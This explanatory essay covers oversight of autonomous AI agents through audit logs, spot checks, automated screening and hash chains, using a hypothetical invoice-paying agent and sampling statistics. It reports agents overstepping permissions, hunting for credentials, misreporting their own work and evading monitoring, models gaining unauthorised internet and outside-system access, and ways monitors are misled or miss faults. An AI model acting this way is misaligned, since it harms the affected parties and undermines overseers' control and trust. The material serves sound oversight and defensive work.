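# Audit trails and spot checks as oversight of autonomous software agents

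## Why most agent activity goes unread, and what logs and spot checks are for

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, through which it takes a series of actions with little or no human direction between steps. Organisations use agents to write and run code, gather information and handle paperwork, and much of this work happens with nobody watching. Operators keep logs of what the agents did, and occasionally someone reads a small part of them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "oversight" to cover both following what agents do in use and investigating incidents afterwards. How much assurance logs and spot checks give an operator depends on what the logs contain, how much of them people read, how well they read them, and whether they keep doing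 so.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle 10,000 supplier invoices a day. The company is the agent's operator, the organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. A run is all the agent's work on one invoice. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the purchase order, compares the two, checks the supplier's bank details against the company's register, and then either schedules the payment or sends the buyer a question. Each step is a tool call, a single action the agent takes using other software. Between calls, the model produces text as it works out what to do next. This text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

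The transcript of an agent's run records the instructions, the tool calls, their results and, if the operator keeps it, the reasoning trace. An audit trail combines this transcript with records from the systems the agent touched, such as the bank's list of payments and the register's history of changes, so that an investigator can reconstruct the agent's actions. If the log is tamper-evident, a reader can also detect later changes to any entry.

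Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details, and the agent updates the register and pays. Every tool call succeeds, and nothing triggers an alert. The transcript looks much like the other 9,999 until someone asks why the bank details changed.

Real agents go wrong in similarly unremarkable ways. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job"; it searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and finds it tricky to catch because the agent is doing ordinary problem-solving, with no hostile reasoning to notice,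 but goes further than the user would have allowed.

At the invoice company, a clerk checks 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily runs, a sampling rate of 1%. At two minutes an invoice, this takes her three hours and twenty minutes. Checking all 10,000 would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 clerks working eight-hour shifts, so the company would need a whole department to redo the agent's work.

Some real operators have far more agent activity to review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking three things in public, one of which is oversight of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month.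 A person who spent one second on each decision would need almost 32 years without sleep to review them all. Automated monitors do nearly all of the reading. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person. These are the company's own figures, and an AI developer is not a typical employer, but the shortage of readers does not seem limited to engineering. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would spend half their working week reading if they read everything their agents produced.

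### Six ways to oversee an agent

An operator that cannot read everything has to choose what to review and when. The table sets out the options for the invoice agent. Screening is an automated pass over all records that flags some for people to read. In a spot check, a reviewer picks a small part of the activity, at random or by judgement, and reviews it.

| Method | What it can still prevent | What it can only discover |
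|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The wrong payment itself, if the clerk sees the fault | Nothing further: a fault that she approves goes through as authorised |
| Watching live | The remaining steps of the run | Steps the agent has already taken |
| Screening every record | The payment, if the screen runs first and can block; otherwise repeats of the fault | Flagged faults in completed runs, if the screen runs afterwards |
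| Spot checks | Repeats of a fault, and the loss itself if the bank can still recall the money | Faults in the invoices that the clerk happened to pick |
| Periodic review, such as a monthly reconciliation | A bad pattern continuing into the next month | Duplicates, drifting totals and other faults that no single invoice shows |
| Investigation after a complaint | The next occurrence | What happened and how far it spread, if the records survive |

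On paper, approval is the safest option in the table. By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A careful user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does show that most interruptions change nothing. They also slow the work down. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for human input. Watching live also takes time, because someone has to sit through the run, and Anthropic found in February 2026 that the longest-running Claude Code sessions went on for more than 45 minutes before the agent stopped.

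Screening uses a machine instead of a human for at least the first review. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without screening, as do edits inside the user's own project. A second model, called the classifier, checks all other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more slowly about any action it blocked.

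Anthropic tested the full auto mode system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and on 52 real overeager actions, where it let 17% through. That 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, argues more generally in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations never write the boundary down. Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement on no approval at all, arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes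 infrastructure.

The timing of the screen matters as much as its accuracy. Detection lag is the time between an action and its discovery by someone able to respond, and when it is short, that person can sometimes still prevent part of the harm. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The training run was still going, so the responders could stop whatever the model might have done next. Other faults were discovered only after weeks or months, when the operator could do little about them.

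Practice varies between companies and within them, so an operator that says it "monitors its agents" may be screening every action or only a small sample. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviews activity as it accumulates and sends alerts within minutes, while Google DeepMind has used a prototype that reviews tasks afterwards and a live monitor for one of its agents. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that a monitor on Anthropic's main internal platform screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. In another part of Anthropic's traffic, monitors covered only a 0.2% sample as of mid-July, and Diario TI notes that the unauthorised actions during the company's cybersecurity tests occurred in that part.

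### What a check is for

People who argue about whether spot checks work often have different purposes in mind. A check can catch a particular fault, estimate how often faults occur, deter misconduct, or establish afterwards who was responsible. A method that does one of these well may be nearly useless for another.

Random spot checks are a weak way to catch a particular fault. If one of the day's 10,000 invoices is fraudulent and a clerk reads 100 at random, there is a 99% chance that she never opens it. Suppose ten invoices a day are faulty and the company instead screens every invoice with the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, though those rates might not carry over to invoices. The screen would flag about 40 good invoices and eight faulty ones each day. The clerk would read 48 invoices instead of 100 and see eight faults a day, rather than about one every ten days. The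 screen would still miss about two faults a day, and she could not tell this from the flagged invoices.

Random samples are useful for estimating how often faults occur. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for analysing agent behaviour. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresented success, such as an agent that said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. A similar share contained severe evasion of monitoring. An operator can use such rates for planning, but they don't identify the bad runs in the operator's own logs. At a 2% fault rate, the invoice agent would make 200 bad payments a day, and the clerk would see about two of them. She would soon have a fair idea of the rate, but about 198 suppliers a day would still be paid incorrectly.

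The estimate also depends on how she picks the invoices. If she uses her judgement and pulls the largest ones, or those from new suppliers, she will probably save the company more money, but she can't use her results to estimate the overall fault rate. Counts of flagged cases are also an unreliable guide to that rate. Anthropic's offline monitor flags one or two cases per 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company measures its oversight by coverage (roughly, how much the monitors see), latency (how fast they see it) and escalation rate (how much they pass on), none of which measures what the monitors miss. Any estimate by human reviewers will also be too low if their sensitivity, the probability that they recognise the fault in a faulty item they check, is below 100%.

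Spot checks deter a supplier from padding an invoice, or an employee from approving a padded one, only if that person knows that checks happen, can't predict which items will be checked, and expects consequences if a check finds a fault. Secret checks find faults and estimate how common they are just as well as announced ones, but they don't deter anyone. A review on the first of every month gives people time to tidy up. Whether the prospect of a check changes what a software agent does is a separate question. Much of the deterrent effect on people comes from the fear of losing a job or a contract, which has no obvious counterpart for agents.

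Establishing responsibility requires the full record of one run rather than a sample of many. When a supplier complains in March that a payment in January went to the wrong account, the investigator needs to know what instructions the agent had, which account it used, and who had given it the power to change bank details. Whether the clerk checked 1% of January's invoices or none of them makes no difference. A complete log that nobody has opened can serve this purpose, even though it has caught and deterred nothing. Reading it later may be expensive, though. After its agents gained unauthorised access to government websites, OpenAI began reviewing its stored data to establish the extent of the breaches, and The Indian Express puts the reported cost at more than $500,000 a day.

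### The case for logs and spot checks, and three doubts

Logs and spot checks don't have to take more staff time when an agent does more work. Software writes the log, and a clerk who spends three hours a day on spot checks can keep to three hours if the agent's workload doubles, although she then checks half as large a share of its actions. If a person had to review every action, the hours would grow with the workload, and that much review would be out of proportion for routine, low-value work.

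The argument for checking after the fact is strongest when the operator limits what the agent can do. Suppose the invoice agent cannot pay more than £5,000 without a signature, cannot edit the supplier register, and schedules payments two days ahead so that staff can cancel them. Most of what can still go wrong is then small or reversible, and a fault found the next afternoon does little more harm than one stopped beforehand. Auto mode applies the same reasoning. Edits inside a project skip the classifier because developers can review them later in version control, the system that keeps every earlier state of the code. The argument therefore holds only for harms that people can still undo when they find them.

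An agent's records may be incomplete. Arora includes an agent that edits its own activity logs among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss. The reasoning trace may also become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Taylor and colleagues report from pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

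Spot checks can also miss rare faults. A clerk who finds nothing wrong in 100 invoices has learned something about common errors but very little about the one payment in 50,000 that empties an account. If she reads invoices one at a time, she will miss some faults however many she checks. Arora's list also includes slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and coordination between agents that is visible only across the group.

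The last doubt is whether people will keep checking carefully. In her first week the clerk spends two minutes reading each invoice properly. After six months without a serious fault, she may spend only twenty seconds. Psychologists call this automation complacency, which means that people check an automated system less because they have come to expect it to work. Her manager may also start to borrow her for other work on busy days and, when nothing bad follows, stop thinking of the missed checks as missed. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules because they have caused no apparent harm. If she still ticks a box for every invoice she opens, the record won't show that her checks have become shorter.

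## What a sample or a clean record can prove

Even if the clerk is as careful in her sixth month as in her first week, and the records she reads are complete, her spot checks can miss faults because she opens only some of the invoices. Basic probability is enough to work out how likely she is to catch a fault, and how much her manager can conclude if she finds none.

### The chance of catching at least one fault

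If a reviewer picks runs at random at a sampling rate f, each faulty run has a probability of 1 − f of being left out of her sample. If k runs are faulty, the probability that she opens none of them is (1 − f)^k, so the probability that she opens at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

She may also open a faulty run without recognising the fault. If her sensitivity is s, her chance of catching any particular faulty run falls to f·s, and her chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f·s)^k.

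Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives real numbers for the formula. The company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The table shows how a random sample of those runs would have done with a reviewer who recognises every fault and with one who recognises 80% of them, a figure assumed here for illustration.

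| Sampling rate | Runs read | Chance of catching at least one of the six, s = 1 | Chance of catching at least one of the six, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 39% |
| 39.3% | about 55,400 | 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | over 99.9% |

A 1% sample would probably have missed all six affected runs. Reviewers would have had to sample about 55,400 runs for a 95% chance of including even one. Runs can also be long, and each of the affected ones involved at least ten hours of active work by the model.

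Anthropic used an automated search to review the whole set of runs rather than a sample, and found six affected runs, though there may have been more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained a seventh affected run. Random sampling can fail in the same way, because a reviewer can't pick a run that is missing from her list, whatever her sampling rate.

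At the invoice company, a clerk who checks 1% of the invoices and notices 80% of the faults in them catches 0.8% of all faults, or one in 125. On average, about 124 bad payments go out for each one she catches, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that more than 370 go out before her first catch.

### What 3,000 clean checks leave open

The clerk checks 3,000 invoices in a 30-day month. Suppose she finds no faults. If the true fault rate is p and she recognises every fault, the probability of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest fault rate still reasonably compatible with a clean month is the p that makes this probability 5%. This 95% upper bound is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

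If a clerk checks 3,000 invoices in a month and finds no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 0.1%. At 10,000 invoices a day, that allows up to ten bad invoices a day, or 300 in the month. The true number may well be zero, but if the rate were above the bound, a month this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. If the clerk recognises only 80% of faults, her 3,000 checks are equivalent to 2,400 perfect ones, and the bound rises to 12.5 bad invoices a day.

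Rare faults take far longer to rule out. To put the same kind of bound on an error that affects one payment in 50,000, she would need 150,000 clean checks, which would take a little over four years at 100 a day.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of six bad runs, a reviewer has to read 39% of the runs, however many there are. The bound from the rule of three depends instead on the number of checks, and hardly on the share of runs checked. A company with 3 million invoices a month therefore gets the same 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean checks as a smaller company would, although for the larger company 0.1% means up to 3,000 bad payments a month.

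The 297,000 invoices the clerk did not open count towards the record only if somebody else would have noticed a fault in them. Suppliers will complain if they aren't paid, so the company's record on missed payments covers many more invoices than the clerk checked. They may not report being paid twice, so the unopened invoices may not count towards the record on double payments.

### How periodic review adds delay

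Suppose the agent starts making ten bad payments a day. With 100 checks a day and 80% sensitivity, the clerk catches the first one after about 13 days on average. By then, about 130 bad payments have gone out.

If she instead saves up her checks and does all 3,000 on the last day of the month, her chance of catching at least one fault by the end of the month is still 91%. But she cannot catch anything before day 30, when the agent has already scheduled 300 bad payments. If payments leave the account two days after the agent schedules them, she can still cancel about 20.

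A review can also miss the problem. If a problem starts at a random time and continues, and a review every T days has a probability q of catching it, the average time until it is caught is T × (1/q − 1/2) days. For a monthly review that catches the problem half the time, that is 45 days. The formula applies only to faults that continue. If January's review misses a single bad payment, the company may never find it, because February's review covers February's invoices.

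### Predicting the next month from the last

A manager deciding whether to keep the agent on invoices wants to know how it will perform in the coming months. To forecast this from past checks, he needs a starting belief about how often the agent makes mistakes, which statisticians call a prior. Bayesian statistics is the set of rules for updating a prior with evidence.

One simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every fault rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. Averaged over those rates, the probability of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next m runs will be clean after n clean ones: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is just over 50%, so after 3,000 clean checks there is only about an even chance that another 3,000 would also be clean. The manager could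 be 95% confident that the next 158 would all be clean, but not a longer run.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for programs that run continuously. To an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length before its first failure. They were writing about computers whose failure could kill people. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An observer with no other knowledge would need to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000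 years, to give it even odds of running for another billion.

How much a clean record can prove depends heavily on the observer's prior beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, two numbers, a and b, represent those beliefs. If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a. When a is 1, b has the same effect as extra failure-free time added to the program's record. An engineer with a b of 999,000 hours would then need only 1,000 hours without failure to give the program even odds of lasting a million more. Nearly all of her confidence comes from her prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can be legitimate, but only if they have a scientific basis.

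The same thing can happen at the invoice company. Suppose one manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is incapable of a certain error, and otherwise assumes a uniform prior over its error rate. After 3,000 clean checks, he would be 99.97% sure that it is incapable of the error, and almost certain that the next 3,000 checks would be clean. A colleague who used only the uniform prior would put the chance of another 3,000 clean checks at 50%. They have seen the same evidence, and that evidence isn't enough to tell which of them is right. For fraud, at least, the first manager's belief is hard to defend, because fraudsters keep inventing invoices that the agent has never seen.

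### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion without using a prior. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

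Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure data from an experiment on six programs to the reliability they wanted. They estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because engineers first find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system, total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average.

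Few operators need an invoice agent to be as reliable as a flight computer. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. An agent can process test invoices around the clock, but the tester also has to check each answer, which Butler and Finelli note often takes much longer than running the program. Showing that the agent makes fewer than one bad payment in a million would take 3 million clean checks. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or about 50 years for one full-time clerk. An agent that only just met this standard would still make a bad payment about every 100 days if it made 10,000 payments a day.

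Some software has achieved very high reliability in use. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from operating a great many copies, and telephone users notice failures. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic about measuring reliability, arguing that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

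### How far a good record justifies fewer checks

A clean record is still a reason to check a proven agent less heavily than a new one. How much less depends on what a fault costs. Suppose a check costs the company 60p, which is two minutes of the clerk's time at £18 an hour, and suppose she recognises every fault. With a uniform prior, the expected fault rate after n clean checks is 1/(n + 2). After 100 clean checks, another one pays for itself if catching a fault would save more than about £60. After 3,000, the saving would have to be more than about £1,800. A record of 3,000 clean checks would therefore justify dropping most checks of £200 invoices while keeping those of £20,000 invoices.

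This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the agent may get worse, which is one reason to keep checking. Manufacturers face the same problem with suppliers and often handle it with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the number of faulty items is within a limit. ISO 2859, an international standard for this kind of inspection, includes switching rules for adjusting the amount of inspection based on recent results.

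Inspection starts at a normal level. If two out of five consecutive batches fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection, usually with the same sample size but a lower limit on faulty items. The inspector returns to the normal level after five consecutive passes. After a long enough run of good batches, the inspector may switch to reduced inspection, with a sample about two-fifths of the normal size, if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees. Reduced inspection ends if a single batch fails. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting batches until the supplier has improved the process.

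An operator could apply similar rules to an agent. The main advantage is that the operator decides in advance when checks can be reduced and when the reduction ends, so nobody has to decide on a busy day whether the checks still matter. But the standard's sample sizes suit common faults. If a company treats each day's 10,000 invoices as a batch and sets the acceptable level at 1% faulty, normal inspection means checking 200 and accepting the batch with up to five faults. A day with 100 bad invoices would pass about 98% of the time, which may be acceptable for screws but not for payments.

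With fewer checks, it also takes longer to discover that the reduction was a mistake. If the clerk goes from 100 checks a day to 40 and the agent then starts making ten bad payments a day, she will take about 32 days on average to catch one, instead of about 13.

### When the agent changes, the old record counts for less

All these calculations assume that the agent and its work stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Even a repair can add a new fault, and they argue that the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without trouble.

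Operators change their agents often. If the invoice company switches to a new model on day 20, only the last 1,000 of the month's 3,000 checks are about the current agent, so the upper bound rises from 10 to 30 bad invoices a day. New tools make new faults possible. Even a long clean record from an agent that cannot edit the supplier register doesn't show what the agent would do if it could. New tasks can also bring new faults, since an agent with a perfect record on domestic invoices may never have had to convert a currency.

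An operator could reasonably give a new version some credit for the success of earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it succeeds again after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions this is about 92%, which is encouraging but leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next version falls short. They think the formula's assumptions are probably too optimistic, since it treats the new product as similar to the old ones and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity.

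Anthropic's later tests show how much models from one company can differ. Its researchers simulated a misconfigured hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. The rate was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for the newer Claude Mythos 5, and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, experience with Opus 4.7 would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tested an exercise of this kind.

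### Better ways to use the same hours

Random samples work well when faults are common. If 2% of the agent's invoices were faulty, the clerk would expect to find about 60 faults in 3,000 checks. Her estimate would usually fall between 1.5% and 2.5%, which is precise enough for most decisions. She would learn much less from a single day's 100 checks, since she would have a 13% chance of finding no faults at that rate.

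To catch rarer faults, she can check more invoices where the risk is higher. She can do this with stratified sampling, dividing the invoices into groups, or strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 invoices involve new bank details. A simple random sample of 100 would include about two of them. If she instead checks 80 of those 200 and 20 of the other 9,800, her chance of checking any particular invoice with new bank details rises from 1% to 40%. She can still estimate the overall fault rate if she weights each group's fault rate by the group's size.

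But she learns less about the other 9,800. After a clean month she has checked only 600 invoices from that group, so by the rule of three, that group alone could still contain up to 49 bad invoices a day. If the real danger turns out to be duplicate payments to long-standing suppliers, she has moved her checks away from it.

Checking the environments in which agents run can also help. Anthropic found that all seven affected runs took place in test environments built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Because the open connection was part of the environment, a single test of each environment could have revealed it without anyone reading a transcript. In its July report, Anthropic listed careful validation of internet access before testing among the measures that would have helped surface the problem sooner.

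Screening can increase the yield much more. Suppose an automated screener catches 90% of affected runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Applied to the 141,006 runs, it would flag about 1,410 harmless runs and, on average, 5.4 of the six affected ones, leaving a person about 1,415 runs to read. A random sample of that size would include an average of 0.06 affected runs, so the flagged set would contain about 90 times as many. This multiplier is the screener's sensitivity divided by the share of all runs that it flags. The reader would still go through about 260 flagged runs for each affected one, and could miss some of the affected runs.

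Anthropic used a two-stage version of this approach when it widened its search in August. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Earlier searches had also already found these four, and both they and the new search may have missed incidents that are harder to spot.

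### Clustered faults and shared blind spots

Faults often come in groups, because one cause can affect many runs. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July count were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same organisation. A 10% random sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, but only a 0.3% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents. But a reviewer who finds one fault in a cluster knows where to look for the rest.

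A clean month also means something different if bad invoices come in clusters. After 3,000 clean checks, there could still be 300 bad invoices in the month. They could be spread out at ten a day, or they could all arrive on one day if a fraudster sends a batch. On that day 3% of the invoices would be bad, and the clerk would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in her sample of 100. Her manager might plan for small daily losses and then face the whole month's losses in one day.

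The bound can be weaker if she takes all of the day's 100 invoices from a single hour, because invoices from the same hour tend to resemble one another and each additional one adds less information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With 100 invoices from each sampled hour and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 6. Her 3,000 checks then give about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the bound rises from ten bad invoices a day to about 60.

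A screener's average catch also does not show how likely it is to miss every affected run. If a screener with 90% sensitivity misses each of six affected runs independently, the chance that it misses all six is one in a million. If a single weakness makes it miss either all six or none, the chance is 10%. It catches an average of 5.4 runs in both cases.

A second screener helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two screeners each miss 5% of the faults in ordinary runs and 55% of those in difficult runs, and one faulty run in ten is difficult. Each misses 10% of faults overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of run, about 3.3% of faults get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent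 across all runs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on software built in several separate versions, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several versions still brings some gain in reliability over a single version.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers left only the tool calls and their results. The company's investigators had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only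 on what the model said it believed.

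## What can be reconstructed from an agent's logs

A spot check or a supplier's complaint can reveal that an agent paid the wrong account. An investigator then has to work backwards from the payment, often weeks later, and can use only the records the company chose to keep before anything went wrong.

### Five questions about one payment

Suppose the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details in January and paid £4,200 to a fraudster. The investigator needs a different record to answer each of these questions: what the agent did, in what order, which agent acted and on whose authority, what effect it had, and why it did it.

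| Question | Record that answers it | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call, with its parameters and result | The log names the tool but omits the account number |
| In what order? | Timestamps from a reliable clock, and a running number for each entry | The log omits failed attempts, or two systems' clocks disagree |
| Which agent, and on whose authority? | A distinct identity for each agent, and the name of whoever approved or delegated the work | Several agents share a login, or one agent passes work to another |
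| With what effect? | The logs of the bank, the supplier register and any other affected system | Those logs expired before anyone asked for them |
| Why? | The exact text the model received, and its reasoning trace | Software shortened the text before the model saw it, or nobody kept the trace |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a log's coverage, the share of relevant actions it records, from its fidelity, the share of necessary details it keeps about each action. The paper gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but not the query or the data returned. This log has good coverage, but nobody could tell from it what the agent looked up.

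An investigator needs a record of failed attempts to reconstruct the order of events. Suppose the agent tries to pay £6,000, hits its £5,000 limit, and then sends two payments of £3,000. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the investigator sees only two ordinary payments and has no reason to suspect that the agent was getting round the limit.

Shared credentials make it hard to identify who acted. If six agents log in to the supplier register under one account, the register's history shows only that the account changed a supplier's bank details. Delegation causes a similar problem. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that passes a task to another, which uses a third party's tool to call an outside service. The log may contain the second agent's call but not who started the task.

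The agent's own transcript is weak evidence of its effects. A tool may report "success" for a payment that the bank rejects an hour later. Transluce's study of coding sessions found that agents also misreport their own work. The investigator therefore needs the bank's records and the register's history, but other companies may control these and delete them on their own schedules. If the register keeps its history for only 30 days, keeping transcripts for a year doesn't help the investigator confirm an older change.

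To work out why an agent acted, an investigator needs the exact text the model received. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions can come from the task, the software around the model and the model's provider, so piecing them together can be difficult. Long runs make this harder because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and agent software often replaces older messages with a summary to make room. Suppose an agent is told to confirm new bank details by phone before paying, but the summary omits that instruction. The agent then pays without having the instruction, and an investigator who reads the full transcript would wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

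One missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. Nian and colleagues consider rules that software can check, such as "a change of bank details needs prior approval". An investigator who applies such a rule to a log may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log is insufficient to tell. If no relevant entry contains a field the rule depends on, the log is insufficient however many entries it has. An invoice company with 10,000 detailed transcripts a day but no record of who approved what could not establish compliance with this rule for any of them.

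### Why rerunning the agent may not settle it

An investigator who gives the agent the same invoice again may not see the same behavior, because language models usually choose each word, or part of a word, partly at random from a set of likely ones. An early difference then changes what the agent reads and does later. If an agent had a 99% chance of repeating its original choice at each of 50 steps, it would repeat the whole run only about 60% of the time.

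Turning off the random choice helps, but the provider may have updated the model since January. Small differences in how its servers do the arithmetic can also still change a close decision. The register also now contains the fraudster's account number, so the agent would find that the invoice matches the register.

Repeated reruns are more useful as an experiment. Suppose the investigator restores the register to its January state and runs the agent 100 times on the original invoice, and it pays 40 times. She then deletes a sentence from the invoice saying that the supplier has already confirmed its new account, and the agent pays only three times in another 100 runs. This is good evidence that the sentence makes the agent more likely to pay, although it can't prove why the agent decided as it did in January. The experiment works only if she has the exact instructions and tool results from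 the original run.

### How a hash chain works

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the records. A hash chain is a common way to make tampering with a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

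In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters (a real SHA-256 hash has 64).

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07, opened invoice 4471 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:09, changed supplier's account to one ending 8810 | 7c1e | b09d |
| 3 | 14:02:11, scheduled £4,200 to account ending 8810 | b09d | 52fa |

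The recorder writes entry 1 and computes its hash, 7c1e. It copies 7c1e into entry 2, then hashes entry 2, including the copied value, to get b09d. It then copies b09d into entry 3.

If someone edits entry 2 so that the account ends in 2345, the hash of entry 2 changes to, say, e3d8, but entry 3 still contains b09d. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will see the mismatch and can trace it to entry 2.

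A forger who controls the whole log could make the chain consistent again by replacing b09d in entry 3 with e3d8. But the hash of entry 3 would no longer be 52fa. If the company had sent 52fa to its auditor at the end of the day, the auditor could detect the forgery. A hash chain therefore protects a log much better if somebody outside the forger's control holds a recent hash.

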